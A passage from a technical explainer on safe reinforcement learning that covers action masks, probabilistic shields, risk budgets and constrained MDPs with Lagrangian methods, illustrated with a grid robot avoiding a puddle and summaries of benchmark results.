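The program can also prompt for hints, such as whether the robot did things in the wrong order. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. When it used them to exclude formulas, it succeeded in only 43 of 80 runs in the environments. A language model's translation could also serve as a hint, but since it is often wrong, using it as the first guess would be safer than searching only among formulas that resemble it.

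The method searches only formulas up to a chosen size. By Roy and Huang's way of counting, the strong formula has size 3 and the weak one, as written above, has size 6, so a low limit might exclude the formula the owner means. The program also treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong one permanently removes the correct formula. If an owner makes a mistake on 2% of walks, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 answers is about 28%. Asking the decisive questions twice would help. Roy and Huang haven't yet tested the method with people.

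The result may also hold only for the environment in which the owner checked it. In one test, a simulated taxi can't deliver a passenger without picking one up, so "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up and then deliver" are equivalent, and no question can distinguish them. If the robot later moves to an environment where it can satisfy one without the other, the owner needs to check the formula again.

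### Testing the labels

Even the right formula fails if its labels are wrong. "Go to the door" could mean entering the door cell or coming right up to the door. Asking the owner whether one particular walk follows the instruction can settle which is meant. In this walk, the robot goes along the bottom and up the right wall to the cell just below the door, turns back for the key and then goes to the door. The walk satisfies both formulas if "door" covers only the door cell, but violates both if it also covers the neighbouring cells, so the owner's answer decides what the label should cover, whichever formula is right.

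Then somebody has to test whether the robot applies the labels correctly. A person can label a sample of camera images by hand and compare the results with the robot's. The statistical bound that Roy and Huang use to test formulas also applies here. If the robot labels P randomly chosen images without an error, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P, with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if it labels all 300 images in a random sample correctly, its error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

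This applies only if the sample resembles what the robot will see in use, and a 1% error rate may still be too high. If errors are independent, a robot that enters 20 cells has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong label. Some errors also matter more than others. A robot that fails to notice the key stays away from the door unnecessarily, but one that mistakes a coin for the key is then free to go to the door for the rest of the episode. Coins and other objects that look like keys therefore need a separate test.

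## Enforcing an instruction by blocking actions

Once an instruction and its labels are correct, the most direct way to make the robot obey is to block the actions that would break the instruction. An action mask lists the permitted actions for each state. A shield uses a model of the environment to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation later, and it blocks or replaces the risky ones. Either can work before the robot has learned anything.

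### Masking every part of the learner

Q-learning uses the set of actions twice at each step, once to choose a move and once to update the table. The mask has to apply both times:

- Choice: take the permitted action with the highest Q(s, a), or a random permitted action when exploring.
- Update: in the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), take the maximum only over the actions that the mask permits in s′.

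If the designer masks only the update, the robot can still walk into the puddle. Masking only the choice causes a less obvious error. The robot never makes the banned move, so that move's entry keeps its starting value. This does no harm in the original grid, where entries start at zero and no reward is negative. But suppose each move has a reward of −1, which some designers add to encourage exploration. The learned values become negative, and the untouched zero is then the highest entry in every cell next to the puddle. In the cell to the left of the puddle, bumping into the wall leaves the robot where it is, so that move has the value −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Going up leads to a cell whose best value is −1, so it has the value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The robot therefore keeps bumping into the wall, because the update still counts the zero for a move the robot can never make.

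Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. A neural network typically assigns a preference z_a to each action a, and the probability of a is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_b) over all actions b. With a mask, the sum runs only over the permitted actions, and banned actions get a probability of 0.

Suppose that, next to the puddle, the unmasked probabilities are 0.7 for moving right into the water and 0.1 for each of the other three moves. The mask bans moving right, so the other moves get 1/3 each. After each move, the learner changes its preferences in proportion to the return multiplied by the gradient of log π(s, a). If the robot moved up, the gradient with respect to z_right, the preference for moving right, is 0 with the mask and −0.7 without it. If the return was −1, a learner that omits the mask from this calculation raises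 its preference for the banned move. The mask still blocks that move here, but the network uses the same weights in other states, so the error can spread to states where moving right is permitted.

PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, also divides an action's new probability by its old one to limit the size of each update. If the software stores the masked 1/3 as the old probability and uses the unmasked 0.1 as the new one, the ratio is 0.3 before the policy has changed. The opposite mistake, masking the update but not the choice, lets the robot pick an action whose masked probability is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the update fails.

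Some systems let the agent choose any action and then replace it if it is banned. The learner then needs to know which action to credit. If the robot chooses "right" and the software carries out "up" instead, recording the result under "right" makes the banned move look as good as the safe one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) records the result under the action the robot carried out and sets the target for the rejected action to zero. It adds this correction because, early in training, an imperfect shield may let a harmful but well-rewarded action through, and the agent can then get stuck proposing it. The proof requires that rewards are never negative. If every move lost a point, a value of zero would make the rejected action look best.

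The program in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* doesn't need access to the learner. When the agent tries to enter lava, the program keeps it in place and gives it a large negative reward, −200 or lower in the paper's example. The agent can't tell this apart from the environment's own rules, and it learns to stop trying. The program also stores the blocked state-action pair, so a person has to step in only once for each pair. On the grid, a person would have to step in 12 times if the program treats each floor colour separately.

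### Harm that is already unavoidable

A mask that checks only the next cell is enough on the original grid, where a dry robot always has a dry move available. It fails if the cell below the puddle is icy and a robot that enters it slides up into the puddle whatever it does next. The icy cell is dry, so the mask lets the robot enter it from the start. Every action from there breaks the rule, so the mask cannot permit any of them.

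Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, tested hand-written rules that have this limitation. Each rule forbids an action when nearby objects are in certain positions, such as "if a car is close and directly above, don't go up". Before each move it checks, the program compares the chosen action with the rules and, if the action is unsafe, replaces it with a random safe one. If no action is safe, it picks at random from all actions. One version checks only exploratory moves, and the other ("full guidance") checks every move during training.

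The researchers used five games and trained each agent for 25,000 episodes. The table gives the highest reward during training in the four Atari games:

| Game | No rules | Exploratory moves checked | All moves checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

Deaths or collisions fell in all five games but did not disappear. The reduction was smaller in some games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where a player must plan several steps ahead to avoid being trapped by ghosts. Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which playing safely also helps the score, so the higher rewards may not carry over to tasks where safety and reward conflict. In the fifth game, Crossroad, they also tried a penalty for collisions instead of rules, but the agent with the penalty did no better than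 an agent with neither penalty nor rules.

Looking two or three steps ahead would solve the problem on the ice, but a heavy vehicle may require looking much further ahead. A fixed number of steps therefore works only if it covers the longest delay between a fatal action and the resulting harm.

### Computing a shield

A shield avoids this problem by working backwards from the harm. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in the puddle. The risk of an action is the average of V_min over the states it may lead to:

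risk(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′)

In any state where no violation has happened yet, V_min(s) is the risk of the least risky action. Software can solve these equations by setting V_min to 1 in the puddle and 0 everywhere else, then recalculating V_min for every state until the values stop changing.

Suppose the ice is less slippery. Whatever the robot tries on the icy cell, it has a 20% chance of sliding into the puddle, and otherwise the move works normally. The risks are then:

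| Cell | Up | Right | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Icy cell | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

At the start, moving left or down bumps the robot into a wall, and it can still take the dry route afterwards. On the ice, bumping into the bottom wall is riskier than leaving, because the robot may face the risk of the ice again. The move from the start onto the ice has a risk of 0.2 even though the icy cell itself is dry, and a one-step mask does not account for this risk.

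Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning software. For the icy grid, the procedure would be:

1. Write an abstract model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. Here that means the cell, the moves and the chance of slipping, but not the floor colour. TempestPy uses a modelling language called PRISM. If other agents are present, the model can treat them as opponents who try to cause harm.
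2. State the safety property, such as "the robot never enters the puddle", with a time limit if desired. For an instruction about order, the model also has to include the automaton's state.
3. Calculate the risk of every action in every state. TempestPy does this once, before training.
4. Choose a threshold. With 0.05, the shield blocks the move from the start onto the ice.
5. Write a function that translates the robot's observations into states of the abstract model.
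6. Choose whether to block before or after the agent decides. A "pre-shield" gives the agent a mask, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts one. A "post-shield" replaces an unsafe choice and works with any algorithm, but the replacement may bias learning.
7. Choose a fallback. If a robot somehow ends up on the ice, no action is below 0.05, so the pre-shield permits the two with the lowest risk, left and right. With a post-shield, the designer chooses the replacement, which could be braking, the least risky action or the safe action with the highest Q value.

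Checking an abstract model before learning is an older idea. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) built a small model that used rooms instead of coordinates and moves between rooms instead of single steps. Software then searched this model for plans that met the safety requirements, and the agent could explore only within such a plan.

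Pranger and Könighofer tested TempestPy in two grid environments. They used PPO for training without a shield and a version of PPO that accepts action masks for training with a shield. They averaged five training runs for each setting.

In the first environment, the agent had to reach a goal near lava on slippery tiles, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of the tilt. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 reached a high reward early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

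In the second environment, an adversary patrolled the room, and the shield permitted only actions with no risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent kept getting caught, and its reward stayed low.

These tests are close to a best case because the library generates the abstract model from the same definition as the environment, so the shield's probabilities are correct. The shielded agent also benefited from information about the ice or the adversary that the other agent had to discover. For a real robot, somebody has to build the model, and that can take considerable effort. TempestPy also lists every state one by one, which currently limits it to small models.

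### Limits for an action and for an episode

With a threshold of 0.05, the risk of a violation over a whole episode can still exceed 5%. Suppose the robot takes ten actions in a row. Each has a 4% chance of causing a violation and, if it doesn't, leaves the robot a safe way to continue. The shield permits all ten because each action's risk is below the threshold. The chance of completing them without a violation is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66.5%, so the total risk is about 33.5%.

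Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own risk limit, and these limits add up to the limit for the episode. For a 5% limit over ten steps, they could allow 0.5% per step. If the episode has no fixed length, the limits can shrink, for example to 3.0% for the first action, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third, so that even infinitely many add up to 5%. Each limit has to cover the risk from both the proposed action and a backup policy that takes over afterwards. If the backup policy has no risk at the start, the total risk can't exceed 5%.

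An equal split is cautious. At 0.5% per step, the shield blocks all ten of the 4% actions, although taking just one would stay within the overall limit. The researchers therefore also describe a running budget, from which the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each action. After one 4% action without a violation, a 5% budget has about 1% left for the rest of the episode.

Mason and colleagues avoid the problem by checking a complete plan. In one of their examples, a robot collects flags in a building with security cameras and must have at least a 75% chance of reaching the exit. Crossing one doorway in full view of its camera has an 18% risk of detection, and crossing another has a 15% risk. Either crossing alone would be acceptable, but a plan that includes both succeeds only 69.7% of the time (0.82 × 0.85). If the robot stays near the edge of each camera's view, the risks fall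 to 6% and 5%, and the plan succeeds 89.3% of the time.

### No perfect shield for a risk limit

A good shield should keep every policy within the risk limit and not interfere with policies that already meet it. When the limit is zero, an ordinary shield can do both by allowing only actions after which the robot can still be certain to avoid harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can do both in general when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

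Their counterexample has five states. In terms of the robot, suppose a turntable sends it to the left or the right with equal probability. On each side there is a puddle, which it can enter or avoid. The owner accepts a 50% chance of getting wet. Consider three policies:

| Policy | On the left | On the right | Chance of getting wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | enter | avoid | 50% |
| B | avoid | enter | 50% |
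| C | enter | enter | 100% |

A and B meet the limit, so the shield should not block any of their actions. When the robot is on the left and about to enter the puddle, A and C have behaved identically, so a shield that permits the move for A also permits it for C. The same is true of B and C on the right. The shield therefore lets C enter the puddle on both sides, and C always gets wet. Giving the shield a record of the whole episode doesn't help, because the policies differ in what the robot would have done on the side it didn't reach.

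A shield has to make some assumption about those other paths, and Heck and colleagues describe three kinds.

An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. For each choice so far, it multiplies the extra risk, compared with the safest choice, by the probability of reaching that point, then adds up the results. With the turntable, entering the left puddle adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit. The right puddle also adds 0.5, so the shield permits both and therefore allows C. On a single path, however, the running total does enforce the limit. In the example with ten actions and a 5% limit, the first action adds 4%. The second would add 0.96 × 4% = 3.84%, bringing the total to 7.84%, so the shield blocks it.

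A pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else, and permits a risk only once the robot has been safe enough to make up for that. With the turntable, it blocks both puddles. This guarantees that the robot stays within the limit, but it also blocks A and B. In the experiments, pessimistic shields were too cautious to be much use.

A saturated shield also guarantees the limit, and permitting any additional policy would break that guarantee. One such shield permits the left puddle and blocks the right one, and another does the reverse. A third lets the robot enter the left puddle with a probability of up to 30% and the right one with up to 70%. At least one saturated shield always exists, but there is no known general method for computing one. The mathematics doesn't determine which puddle should get the allowance, so an owner who cares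 has to decide.

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of an agent's attempted choices. They add each choice to the permitted set if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged set allows would stay within the limit. The order of the log matters because the first puddle in it uses the whole allowance.

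The process can also run during training, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, the robot would get permission to enter the left puddle when the turntable sent it left, and the right puddle when the turntable sent it right. The robot would then always get wet, even though each updated shield would be safe.

The researchers tested the method on grid worlds and on a power-management problem. The table shows two tests with an agent trained only to maximise reward:

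| Shield | Power management, 5% limit: risk | Actions permitted | Corridor, 10% limit: risk | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Fixed allowance per action | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 84.8% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Built during training | 4.7% | 83.9% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

The fixed allowance per action was far too permissive in one test and too strict in the other. The shields built step by step used nearly all of the permitted risk without exceeding it. In the drone tests, they permitted few extra actions for an agent that moved at random, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history from the log. In most tests, the share of permitted actions came close to its highest level after about 40,000 additions.

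*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield guarantees the limit and, under certain conditions, still leaves every safe policy available. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent has to announce how it will divide its risk budget among the possible next states. The announcement supplies the missing information about the path that the robot doesn't take. Before the turntable moves, policy A announces a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5. Policy B announces the reverse. C would need a budget of 1 on both sides, and the shield rejects that.

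The drawback is that the agent has to learn how to divide the risk budget as well as how to move. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with ProbShield, which also divides risk among next states. Both methods used the true probabilities. Their method earned more reward in all four test environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with coloured bombs. In a media-streaming task, however, its measured safety was 95.1%, below the 96% target but within the reported error.

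### When the model is unknown or wrong

If the shield's model gives the icy cell a 0% chance of slipping, the shield sends the robot there as if the cell were safe. A designer who estimates the chance from experience can easily make this mistake. After 100 tries without a slip, the simple estimate is 0%, but the upper limit of a standard 95% confidence interval is 3.6%. After 1,000 tries without a slip, the upper limit is 0.37%.

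Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval like this for every transition, then build the shield for the worst case within the intervals. With a 1% limit on the ice, their shield would block the move after 100 tries and permit it after 1,000. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, they divide the 5% chance of error among the transitions, which widens each interval.

They tested shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a bomb-avoidance grid and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The worst-case shields met the safety requirement, while shields based on simple estimates often missed it when samples were few. With more data, the worst-case shields allowed higher rewards and approached the results of a shield built with the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no policy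 could meet the requirement, so the researchers couldn't build a shield at all. They measured safety over only 15 episodes per evaluation and averaged three runs. Tests of this size can expose large failures, but assurance that a shield meets a requirement such as 99% has to come from the proof.

Samples alone also can't show that a transition is impossible, so the researchers assume that the designer knows either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for any that do. Their method needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the samples have to come from a simulator or earlier data.

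Recovery-based shields take a different approach and check whether a backup policy could still rescue the robot after the proposed action. RECREG, the system by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains one policy for reward and another to avoid violations. It has three versions:

- If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the limit holds from the start of training.
- If the agent estimates the probabilities, the guarantee begins only after it has visited every pair of state and action often enough. The required number grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks and ε′ is the permitted error. With 16 cells, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, that is already 16 million visits per pair, before a logarithmic term and a constant.
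- If the agent learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

In tests on small environments, the versions of RECREG nearly always reached the required level of safety, and most exceptions were in the larger ones. The main results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't measure violations early on, when an agent that doesn't know its environment's model is most likely to cause them. The researchers also tested RECREG with a learned neural model in the Atari game Seaquest, where one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than the competing methods and had a low rate of violations, but the theory covers this version only if the learned model is accurate.

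*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for machines with continuous movements. The shield uses a statistical model that predicts the machine's next position and how uncertain that prediction is. Before each action, it predicts what would happen if the machine took the action and then handed control to a simple backup controller. It permits the action if the machine would very probably stay safe and return to a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely. For a cart balancing a pole, that region might contain positions where the pole is close to upright. The designer has to supply the backup controller and the region, and the machine has to start inside that region.

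Blocking can also enforce an instruction to do something by a deadline. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) corrects a robot's chosen velocity when it is about to run out of time for a task, such as reaching a charger that may be moving. Suppose the charger is 10 metres away and moves at up to 0.2 metres per second, and the robot has 30 seconds left. In the worst case, it must cover 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 metres. If its top speed is 1 metre per second and disturbances can slow it by 0.1 metres per second, this takes 16/0.9 = 17.8 seconds, leaving about 12 seconds for exploring. The calculation assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, unlike a car.

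### Keeping a good policy available

Blocking an action does not reduce the reward the robot can get if it still has an equally good alternative. The ban on the puddle removes 12 of the grid's 20 shortest routes, leaving eight. If the puddle stretched across the whole room except for one distant gap, the same ban would force a detour.

People can also block actions simply because they are wasteful. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* shows how to do this without removing the best action, even if the person has only a rough idea of each action's value. Let Q* be the true value of an action when the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and let Q_H be the person's estimate, which is never wrong by more than β. In each state, the program keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate:

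Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

The best action always passes, because the 2β margin covers the worst case, in which its estimate is β too low and another action's estimate is β too high. An action that passes can have a true value up to 4β below the best, because the margin allows a gap of 2β between the estimates and the errors in the two estimates can add another 2β.

At the grid's start, heading for the door is worth about 0.59 and bumping into the wall about 0.53. If β = 0.01, every unblocked action is worth within 0.04 of the best, so the program always blocks the bump. If β = 0.02, the permitted gap is 0.08, so the program may allow the bump.

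The paper states the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but proves it only for a single action followed by optimal behaviour. If the agent loses up to 4β on every move, its total loss can reach 4β/(1 − γ). With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.4, or about two thirds of the value of the best route.

The same paper tested blocking for safety in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a heavy penalty added for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an agent without the block performed almost as well as one with it, but its total return over the whole training period was about five times worse. An agent can therefore learn a good policy and still do a lot of damage while learning it, which is the main argument for blocking actions instead of penalising them.

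### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One-step mask or rule | the next action doesn't break the rule | someone can predict the next step, and a permitted action exists |
| TempestPy | each permitted action is below the risk threshold, if any action is | the model's probabilities and the translation of observations are correct |
| Shields by Heck and colleagues, built step by step | the risk of the episode stays within the limit | the model is correct, and the shield has the full history of the episode |
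| Worst-case shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | the same, with a chosen level of confidence | the samples come from the real environment, and the designer knows which transitions are possible or how rare they can be |
| RECREG with an estimated model | the same, with high probability | the agent has visited every pair often enough, and danger shows up within a known number of steps |
| Backup controller by Goodall and Belardinelli | the robot stays safe with high probability | the backup works, the robot starts in its safe region, and the model's uncertainty is accurate |
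| Deadline correction by Yüksel and colleagues | the robot completes its timed tasks in every episode | the tasks are feasible, and the limits on speed and disturbance are right |
| Removing low-value actions | the best action stays available | the person's estimates are never wrong by more than β |

All of these methods also require accurate information about the current state. If the robot's position sensor is off by one cell, even a correctly computed shield checks the risk of the wrong move.

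The guarantees that limit harm apply to the robot with its shield or correction in place, but not necessarily to the policy it has learned. In tests by Quint and colleagues, an agent trained behind a strict block often broke the rule once the researchers removed the block. An owner who wants to switch the shield off after training has to test the policy again without it.

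## Training the agent under a limit on violations

A shield can keep the robot out of the puddle without teaching it to stay out, and it needs a model of the environment. Another approach is to train the robot to obey the rule. The designer records violations as a cost, separate from the reward, and the robot looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. This doesn't require a model, but the robot usually has to break the rule repeatedly to learn what breaks it.

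### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP adds a cost function C(s, a, s′) and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

With several instructions, each one gets its own cost function and limit. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a cost of 1 whenever a particular behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The total then counts violations, so the owner can take the limit almost directly from the sentence:

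| Instruction | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the puddle | 1 per entry | 0 |
| Enter the puddle at most twice | 1 per entry | 2 |
| Get wet in at most 5% of episodes | 1 for the first entry | 0.05 |
| Fetch the key before the door | 1 when the automaton enters "broken" | 0 |

The cost can also come from a model that predicts violations from text.

Limiting the average number of puddle entries to 2 is weaker than the instruction to enter at most twice. A robot that enters the puddle 20 times in one episode out of ten, and never in the others, averages two entries per episode, which satisfies the limit. To enforce "at most twice" in every episode, the designer can add a count of entries to the state, assign a cost of 1 to the third entry only, and set the limit to 0. Because costs are never negative, the average cost can be zero only if the robot has no chance of a violation.

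Discounting also changes the meaning of the limit. With γ = 0.9, an entry on the eleventh move counts as only 0.35, and five entries from then on add up to less than 2. An owner who wants to count violations needs undiscounted totals.

### Two routes and a 5% limit

Suppose the robot chooses between two routes at the start. The short route earns 14 on average but takes the robot into the puddle in 20% of episodes. The long route earns 12 and is always dry. The owner accepts a wet robot in at most 5% of episodes. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, then

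J_R = 12 + 2p and J_C = 0.2p

The limit requires 0.2p ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and earns 12.5.

A robot that never randomises would have to take the long route every time and earn 12. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with a two-state example that this isn't true once there is a constraint. The post adds that random choices are hard to justify in many applications. For example, an owner who asks why the robot got wet may not be satisfied with the answer that it picked the short route at random.

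The limit applies to the average across episodes, not to each one. In 1,000 episodes, the robot takes the short route about 250 times, each time with a 20% risk of getting wet, which is four times the limit. It gets wet about 50 times, always on the short route.

In larger tasks too, an average can hide episodes with much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car during training. With a standard constrained method, the average cost was 16.75 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 53 or more. The paper's own method adds the remaining cost allowance to the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the allowance runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost.

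### Turning the limit into a price

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP is to combine reward and cost in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. Suppose we fix a policy and choose λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy obeys the limit, the minimum is J_R(π), reached at λ = 0. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the constrained problem.

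For the two routes, L = 12 + 0.05λ + p(2 − 0.2λ). The sign of the last bracket determines what the robot does:

| λ | Best choice | Reward | Wet episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | always short | 14 | 20% |
| exactly 10 | any mix | 12 to 14 | 0% to 20% |
| above 10 | always long | 12 | 0% |

Any fixed penalty other than 10 gives all or nothing. At exactly 10, every mix is equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose a quarter. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right fixed weights solve the problem the "scalarization fallacy". It notes an exception for limits near the extremes. For example, if the owner had said "never", any penalty above 10 would have produced the right policy.

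The multiplier is also the rate at which the reward rises as the owner loosens the limit. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% lets p rise to 0.3 and the reward to 12.6. The gain of 0.1 is the multiplier, 10, times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance on a real task, so the algorithm adjusts it during training:

1. Train the agent for a while on the reward R − λC, using any standard algorithm.
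2. Measure the average cost J_C over recent episodes.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Repeat.

The update to the multiplier λ follows from the Lagrangian, whose slope with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 12, and the robot finds its best policy before each update. It takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ rises by 1.8 each round. After six rounds λ is 10.8 and the robot switches to the long route. This puts it 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.6 each round, to 10.2 and then 9.6. At 9.6 the robot goes back to the short route for one round and λ rises to 11.4. From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of three rounds on the long route and one on the short route.

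Over each cycle, the robot takes the short route exactly a quarter of the time. But it never has the right policy, and if training stops at a random moment, the owner gets a robot that always takes one route. Many theoretical guarantees don't rule this out. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains that they usually cover a mixture of all the policies from training, and using that mixture means repeatedly drawing one of them at random. Newer methods converge to a single policy, but extending their guarantees to general kinds of policy, such as neural networks, often requires restrictive assumptions.

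Researchers disagree about whether λ or the policy should change faster. Most algorithms adjust λ slowly and the policy quickly, as in the example. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that this can't work when the best policy is random, and simulates a problem with one state and two actions in which the policy keeps swinging between extremes. When λ changes quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settles on the right mix of actions after a slow approach with some oscillation, but λ doesn't settle on its best value. In practice, a neural network policy changes gradually and may spend time at intermediate probabilities, which could explain why adjusting λ slowly often gives acceptable results.

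### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the multiplier update to a thermostat-like controller that responds only to the accumulated error. Such a controller reacts late and then overshoots. They add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

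The three K's are constants that the designer has to choose. In the original experiments, this rule reduced oscillation and performed better than earlier methods. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this rule and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more general controller, which also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It performed better than both rules, but only in simulation so far.

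A single multiplier is the same in dangerous and safe places, so some methods learn one for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this worsens oscillation, partly because the network that predicts the multipliers can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard. In the grid, that could make the robot avoid the dry cells beside the puddle. The paper adds a penalty that responds immediately when the multiplier lags behind.

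### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to keep the agent within the limit at every update instead of correcting it afterwards. From data collected with the current policy π_k, the algorithm looks for a new policy that increases expected reward while meeting two conditions:

- Its predicted cost is within the limit: J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d. Here A_C(s, a) is how much more cost the action leads to than the current policy's average in that state.
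- It stays within a "trust region", meaning that its action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most δ on average. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The second condition is needed because the prediction uses the states the old policy visits. A very different policy would visit other states, so the prediction could be badly wrong.

On the two-route problem, a robot that starts with the long route would raise p in small steps and stop at 0.25. It would reach one policy with the right mix, without cycling.

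The paper proves that after an update the cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a real guarantee but often a weak one. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the cost could exceed the limit by 140. In practice the algorithm also replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, as *TRC* (2023) describes, so even this bound holds only approximately.

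An earlier benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), found that methods of this type kept rewards high but often failed to stay safe with complex robots. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest.

### Fixed penalties against limits in practice

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find good fixed penalties. A simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each rule, in every combination:

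| Rules enforced | Training runs | Runs that obeyed and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| All three | 343 | 0 |

A finer search might have found a good combination of penalties, but each added rule multiplies the number of runs needed. A limit such as "99% of the time" doesn't require this search, because the algorithm adjusts the penalty itself.

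Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with costs. They first tried 25 fixed multipliers on each task, then compared the best fixed one with two automatic updates at two limits per task. This took 2,480 training runs in total. The average final cost was above the limit in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit with the fixed multiplier, four with the ordinary update and seven with the controller of Stooke and colleagues.

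The fixed multiplier also missed the limit by more in some cases. With a limit of 400, a four-legged robot averaged a cost of 506. On another task with a limit of 25, the average was 4.75, so the agent used little of its allowance. The controller used only one setting, which left out the term for rising cost, so it might do better with tuning. No method was best in every case, and results varied so much between runs that a method with a safe average could still produce an unsafe agent.

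The largest recent comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. They built eight simulated tasks with three difficulty levels each, and trained ten agents per method and task for 500 million steps. The limit was a cost of 25 per episode. A "win" means the highest reward among the methods that stayed under the limit:

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Under the limit |
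|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | fixed penalty of 1 | 1 | 50% |
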